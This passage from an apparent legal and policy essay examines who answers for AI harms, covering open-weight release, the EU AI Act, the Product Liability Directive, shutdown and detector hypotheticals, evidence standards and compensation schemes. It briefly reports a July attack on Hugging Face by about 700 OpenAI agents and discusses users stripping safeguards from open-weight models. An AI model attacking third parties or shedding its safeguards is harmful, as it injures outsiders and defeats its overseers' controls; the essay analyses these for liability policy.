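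Other researchers argue for more caution, though not in direct reply to Gomes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) agrees that people can remove safeguards from hosted models, but notes that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. This objection is serious because a provider that discovers abuse of its fine-tuning service can close the account or the whole service. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), American and British government bodies have recognised limits on releasing the most advanced open weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards. But they have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose such limits. An American government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act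 later.

A staged release avoids some of this conflict. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower danger threshold for a given ability in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because the developer cannot add controls later. Gomes might not object, having accepted that limiting access can reduce risk when a model's abilities are extreme. The paradox is a better argument against broad restrictions on small models than against delaying the release of the few most capable ones.

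### What the law asks of open-weight developers

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from a system built with it, and Article 50's marking duty applies to systems. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) keep open-source systems under Article 50 but exclude open-source components, including models that are not complete systems.

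If a laboratory publishes the weights of an image model and a start-up uses them in an app, the start-up must mark the app's pictures. Releasing the app under an open-source licence brings no exemption, as William Fry, another law firm, confirms. The laboratory has no such duty, although Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines encourage model developers to help with transparency.

JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reported that the first draft of the Code of Practice suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training. The final Code softened its requirements for model-level marking. A strict duty would have been hard to meet because users might easily remove such marks.

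The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. EUbusiness reports that models under a free and open-source licence can qualify for exemptions if they meet transparency conditions. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks, even if they use an open licence. The best time to apply the law is probably before publication, while one identifiable company still controls the weights.

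The Act does much less to constrain people who alter the model afterwards. Gomes points out that under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only someone who modifies a model significantly takes on a provider's obligations. Removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant. These rules could therefore impose legal duties on a company for a large but harmless modification and none on someone who makes a small but dangerous one.

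The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would probably not cover a company that only publishes weights. The Act could cover a company that also hosted its model and earned enough from the system, but a shutdown order would reach only the copies on that company's own servers.

When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies make their weights available, and might try to include publishers. But a covered company must be able to shut its system down, and no publisher can shut down copies on other people's computers. If the Secretary applied the requirement literally, it could become unlawful to publish the largest open-weight models commercially in the United States, which would go much further than anything the bill openly proposes.

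### What a regulator can do about an anonymous user

The law can impose duties on someone who runs an open-weight model at home. People who publish deepfakes in the EU must label them unless the activity is purely personal, and the law firm William Fry reads that exception narrowly. In its example, someone shares a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticise the politician's decisions. The exception would not apply, even if the deepfake looked like a private joke, because it could influence public debate.

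That duty is hard to enforce if the person made the video on their own computer and posted it from an anonymous account. In that case, no AI provider has a record of the request, and the file may carry no mark. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot trace such misuse to its source.

A regulator can still act against the people and companies connected to the user. It may be able to order the social network to remove the video, and investigators may obtain the account's records. In a fraud case, police can trace the victim's payment to a bank account. These methods work the same way whether the fraudster used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Authorities could also press public websites to stop hosting models that people have altered to remove safeguards, which would at least deter casual users.

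The law therefore has an advantage over a safeguard here, because a court can punish a fraudster without controlling the model. But the authorities first have to identify the fraudster and, if the fraudster lives abroad, persuade that country to extradite them. Foreign developers may also fall outside the law. Reed Smith reports that unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system in the EU should not by itself bring its overseas provider under Article 50.

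## Who answers for harm when a safeguard fails

When investigators find the company or person behind an AI system, a court or regulator still has to decide whether that company or person owes anyone money. Four kinds of law may apply, besides any contract between the parties.

| Law | What somebody has to show | Who usually gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm | The injured person |
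| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm, however careful its maker was | The injured person |
| Regulatory fines | A company broke a rule, even if nobody suffered harm | The state |
| Consumer protection | A business misled its customers or treated them unfairly | The state, though customers sometimes get refunds |

### The revised EU directive on defective products

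EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so earlier ones stay under the 1985 rules.

Some countries will miss the deadline for enacting the EU's Product Liability Directive. Less than four months before it, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had draft laws (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). People injured in a late country may have to use the old law for now, because an EU directive does not normally bind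 private companies until the country enacts it.

Only human beings can suffer the damage that the directive compensates. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use solely for work, and the loss of private data. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. Several rules make this easier:

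- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence, though the court can protect its trade secrets. If it fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

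The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

When a court decides whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" is defective, the directive requires it to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A firm that sells an emergency off-switch will therefore struggle to defend one that did not work. The maker of a defective product also cannot reduce what it owes by showing that an attacker contributed to the harm.

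### A shutdown interrupts a hospital's software

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads brain scans and moves urgent ones to the front of the queue. The software relies on a hosted model. When the provider withdraws the model for everyone, the scans go back to their order of arrival, and a doctor sees a stroke patient's scan six hours late.

The patient could sue the hospital for negligence, arguing that a reasonable hospital would have had another model or extra staff ready. The hospital could hardly argue that nobody expected a model to be withdrawn suddenly, because that happened to Fable 5 in June.

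She could also sue the software's maker under the directive. The hosted model fits the directive's definition of a "related service", a digital service without which a product cannot perform one of its functions, and a manufacturer is liable for defective services it chose to connect to its product. If the software failed without warning the staff, she has a good argument that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

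The model's provider would reply that its model stopped but gave no wrong answer. If a government ordered the shutdown, the provider could also argue that any defect came from obeying the law, which is a defence under the directive. That defence would help the software maker much less, because nobody ordered it to leave out a backup.

Causation may be the hardest thing for the patient to prove. Suppose she had a 40 per cent chance of recovering with prompt treatment and a 20 per cent chance after the delay. Courts commonly ask whether the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the harm. Even with prompt treatment she would probably not have recovered, so under a strict application of this test she gets nothing, although the delay halved her chances. Some courts avoid this result by compensating the lost chance itself.

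The provider's log would show when the model stopped and who ordered the stop, and the hospital's would show the failed requests and whether anyone saw a warning. These records could well be enough to decide whether the hospital was careless, but only medical experts can estimate how much the six hours harmed the patient.

The hospital also loses money on overtime and cancelled appointments. It cannot claim these losses under the directive and has to rely on its contract, which may cap what the provider owes. The provider cannot use such a cap against the patient, because the directive forbids contracts that limit liability to an injured person.

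### A detector wrongly labels a student's essay

Suppose one of the nine innocent students fails her course and loses a job offer. The directive compensates lost income or a damaged reputation only when they result from one of the listed kinds of damage, so she could claim under it only if the accusation made her ill. Negligence law in many countries also restricts claims for purely financial loss, especially between strangers, so she would find it hard to sue the detector's provider.

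Her best claim is against the university, which made the decision and often has a contract with her. She would have to show that it broke its own procedures or was unreasonable to rely on the score. The signed report that Delbianco and colleagues propose would help her show this, and her drafts might help more.

Consumer protection law applies if the provider exaggerated what its tool can do. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98 per cent accurate. The Commission said independent testing found it only 53 per cent accurate on general text. Such a case can stop the advertising, but it doesn't restore the grade of a student who was wrongly flagged. A fine under Article 50 wouldn't help the student either, because none of it would go to them.

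A provider that publishes honest error rates is less exposed to liability than one that exaggerates its tool's accuracy, but a university that ignored those rates is more exposed.

### A proved test score, then an injury

Suppose a company sells a symptom-checking app and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that its model recognised 95 per cent of the emergencies in an auditor's test. The app tells a man who is having a heart attack to rest, and he suffers lasting damage.

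Under the directive, the claimant does not have to show that the company was careless, and the proof does not rule out a defect. The proof may even hurt the company's defence. Manufacturers can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but a company whose own test missed one emergency in twenty would struggle to argue this. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, according to Reed Smith.

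A miss rate of 5 per cent is not automatically a defect either, because doctors miss heart attacks too. The court would consider how the company presented the app, and people may expect more from one sold as a replacement for an emergency call than from one sold for general advice. In a negligence case the score would help the company more, as evidence that it tested its product seriously.

If the company kept a committed record of its answers, it could prove that the model that told the man to rest was the version it had tested and not a cheaper one. It could also run new tests on patients like him and prove the results without revealing the model's weights.

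The company might want to offer zero-knowledge proofs in place of its internal documents. A court should resist this, because such proofs verify calculations and cannot replace emails in which engineers worried about missed heart attacks.

### Finding the agent that did it

All three claimants know whose system to complain about, but victims of AI agents may not. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, points out that agents have no bodies, can copy themselves, split and merge, and often consist of several copies of several models. It calls for both "thin" identification, which ties every action to a human who answers for it, and "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can influence their behaviour directly.

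Thin identification would have been enough for the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so identifying the responsible company didn't require working out which agent did what. The hard part was connecting the agents to OpenAI, which took a week after the attack ended.

The law can ease this problem by putting pressure on whoever the victim can find. If an injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, the directive makes the distributor liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them.

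These rules help little against a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and posts it for free, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that gives away a model as part of its business does not get this exemption.

Signed logs of what each agent did would provide much of the thin identification. But a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. Unless another law requires companies to keep logs, a company that keeps few will have little to disclose.

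For thick identification, *How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. The article predicts on theoretical grounds that agents would share control of an A-corp's resources only with agents that have the same goals, so each A-corp would come to act as a single, consistent body that responds to the threat of liability. Owners could still leave an A-corp with too little money to pay its victims, as people sometimes do with ordinary companies. Only the law can create an A-corp, because it is a legal fiction.

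### Proposals in Congress and the gap in Europe

American legislators have mostly looked at a simpler solution, making developers answer for their models. The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If this had been law in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI without having to prove carelessness. The European directive would not have compensated it, because Hugging Face is a company.

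The two Democrats and one Republican sponsoring the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and the text of a discussion draft on 2 December, as Targeted News Service recorded. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the Act would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

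Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would instead create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As of early December, none of these proposals had become law, so American victims still depend mainly on ordinary state law.

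Europe planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the recent incidents with AI agents, including rules for harm that happens during testing, before a product goes on sale.

### Watermarks and signed records as evidence

Courts will have to decide how much weight to give to a mark in a disputed picture or recording. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose combining signed metadata, watermarks and zero-knowledge proofs into one score, and suggest a standard for each setting:

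| Setting | Proposed standard |
|---|---|
| Military force in a populated area | At least a 95 per cent probability that the material is authentic |
| Military force in an uninhabited area | At least 85 per cent |
| A reversible military response without physical force | At least 70 per cent |
| Admitting a recording in court | A likelihood ratio of at least 10 |
| Showing that AI marks meet product rules | The detector finds at least 70 per cent of marks after six kinds of processing, with one false positive in 10,000 |

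A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For the student's essay, a detector that flags 39 per cent of marked texts and 1 per cent of unmarked ones gives a ratio of 39, well over the proposed minimum. But the ratio has to be combined with how likely the claim was to begin with:

P = LR × p / (LR × p + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability before the test, LR is the likelihood ratio and P is the probability after the test. If one essay in ten carries the watermark, P is 81 per cent. If one in a hundred does, P is 28 per cent. A court could therefore admit the same report as evidence in both cases, but the report would meet the usual civil standard, more likely than not, only in the first.

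One set of experiments supports combining several kinds of evidence. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, signed metadata identified 99.8 per cent of untouched files but none after ordinary cropping and compression. The combined system identified 92 per cent after the same cropping and compression, and 41 per cent after deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

However, no file could ever reach the ratio of 10 that the court standard requires. With the paper's published weights for court cases, perfect results from all three sources produce a combined score of 0.748, which its formula converts into a ratio of about 3. Yet the paper reports that most of its test conditions meet the standard. The required ratio also has no basis in the American rule on authenticating evidence, which asks only for enough evidence to support a finding that an item is genuine. The two authors, both law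 students, describe their thresholds as proposed defaults.

Their model jury instruction is more useful. It contains no numbers and lets jurors weigh a signed record or a watermark result against any evidence of tampering. The side that offers the recording still has to prove it is authentic.

### Escrow, bonds and automatic payouts

Code can compensate people for some harms, although critics of governing by code often say it cannot. Suppose an AI model's provider puts €500,000 into escrow, where neither the provider nor the hospital using the model can withdraw it alone, and a program pays the hospital €10,000 for every hour the model is unavailable. After a ten-hour shutdown, the hospital receives €100,000 without needing a lawyer. This works because software can measure the outage, both sides agreed on the hourly rate in advance, and the money is already in escrow.

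The stroke patient gets nothing from it, because she never signed the contract and no program can measure how much the delay harmed her. A program could pay €1,000 to the student and everyone else whom a detector wrongly accuses, but a person would first have to decide which accusations were wrong, because the detector cannot identify its own mistakes.

A bond, which a company deposits in advance against future claims, could cover strangers. But if 400 people each lose €50,000, a €1 million bond covers a twentieth of their losses. A program that pays claims in the order they arrive would compensate 20 people fully and leave 380 with nothing, while one that divides the money equally would give each person €2,500. Somebody has to choose between these rules. The companies most likely to cause harm may also be the least willing to post a bond unless a law requires it.

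Legislators can combine the two approaches. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A compulsory industry fund could automatically pay each victim a modest sum within days, and the courts could decide any further compensation.

### Whether lawsuits compensate people in practice

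A right to sue may not help injured people who cannot get the evidence to prove their claim. Manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure, and Mondaq's *Defective by design* notes that this advantage has long hindered claims over sophisticated technology. European legislators acknowledge in the directive's introduction (available from Folketinget, the Danish parliament) that injured people have had trouble obtaining compensation, partly because growing technical complexity makes evidence hard to gather.

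The new disclosure rules should help. Reed Smith notes that courts can order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially. It adds that Belgium's government accepts that this goes beyond the country's existing procedures. But claimants still have to sue and make a plausible case before they see any evidence.

Legal costs make many smaller claims not worth bringing. A student who has lost €3,000 in fees has little reason to pay a lawyer €15,000 to recover them. The directive lets representatives sue on behalf of several injured people, which spreads the cost. Januschewsky notes that it also removes the €500 that victims previously had to bear themselves for property damage. Neither change helps the student, because her loss is purely financial.

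Delay is harder to solve. The directive covers only products released more than two years after its adoption, and victims have up to three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. By then an AI company may have retired the model, deleted its logs or gone bankrupt. A cryptographic commitment and a signed log preserve the evidence cheaply, which is probably the best way technical safeguards can help victims get compensation.

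The threat of lawsuits also leads companies to settle claims, buy insurance and fix products. So the number of victims who win in court understates what liability achieves, though nobody can say by how much.

### Whether using a safeguard should reduce liability

Companies often ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from liability if they adopt an approved safeguard. Such a rule would reward careful firms and give them some certainty about what the law expects. But a firm might adopt a safeguard for the legal protection and not care whether it worked.

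Suppose a provider has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing €10 million of harm. If it must always pay for that harm, its expected cost is €500,000 a year. A safeguard that reduces the chance to 2 per cent lowers this to €200,000, so a provider that buys the safeguard for €200,000 a year saves €100,000, even without a safe harbour. If a safe harbour removed all liability for adopting an approved safeguard, the provider would gain from buying any approved safeguard that cost less than €500,000 a year, including one that did nothing.

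If the provider has only €1 million to lose, the safeguard saves it an expected €30,000 a year, far less than the cost. A safe harbour would save it at most €50,000, which is still too little to change its decision. To get the safeguard adopted, a legislature would have to require it directly, or require the provider to carry enough insurance that an insurer with more to lose would insist on it.

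In negligence cases, a company can already use a good safeguard as evidence of reasonable care. Precautions help it less under the EU's Product Liability Directive. If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule, its product is presumed defective, but following every rule gives it a defence only if doing so caused the defect.

That seems a sensible balance for compensation, because the injured person needs the money however careful the company was. But fines are meant to change behaviour, so a regulator could reasonably reduce them for a company whose safeguard had passed independent tests and whose logs were complete, as long as the victims could still receive full compensation.
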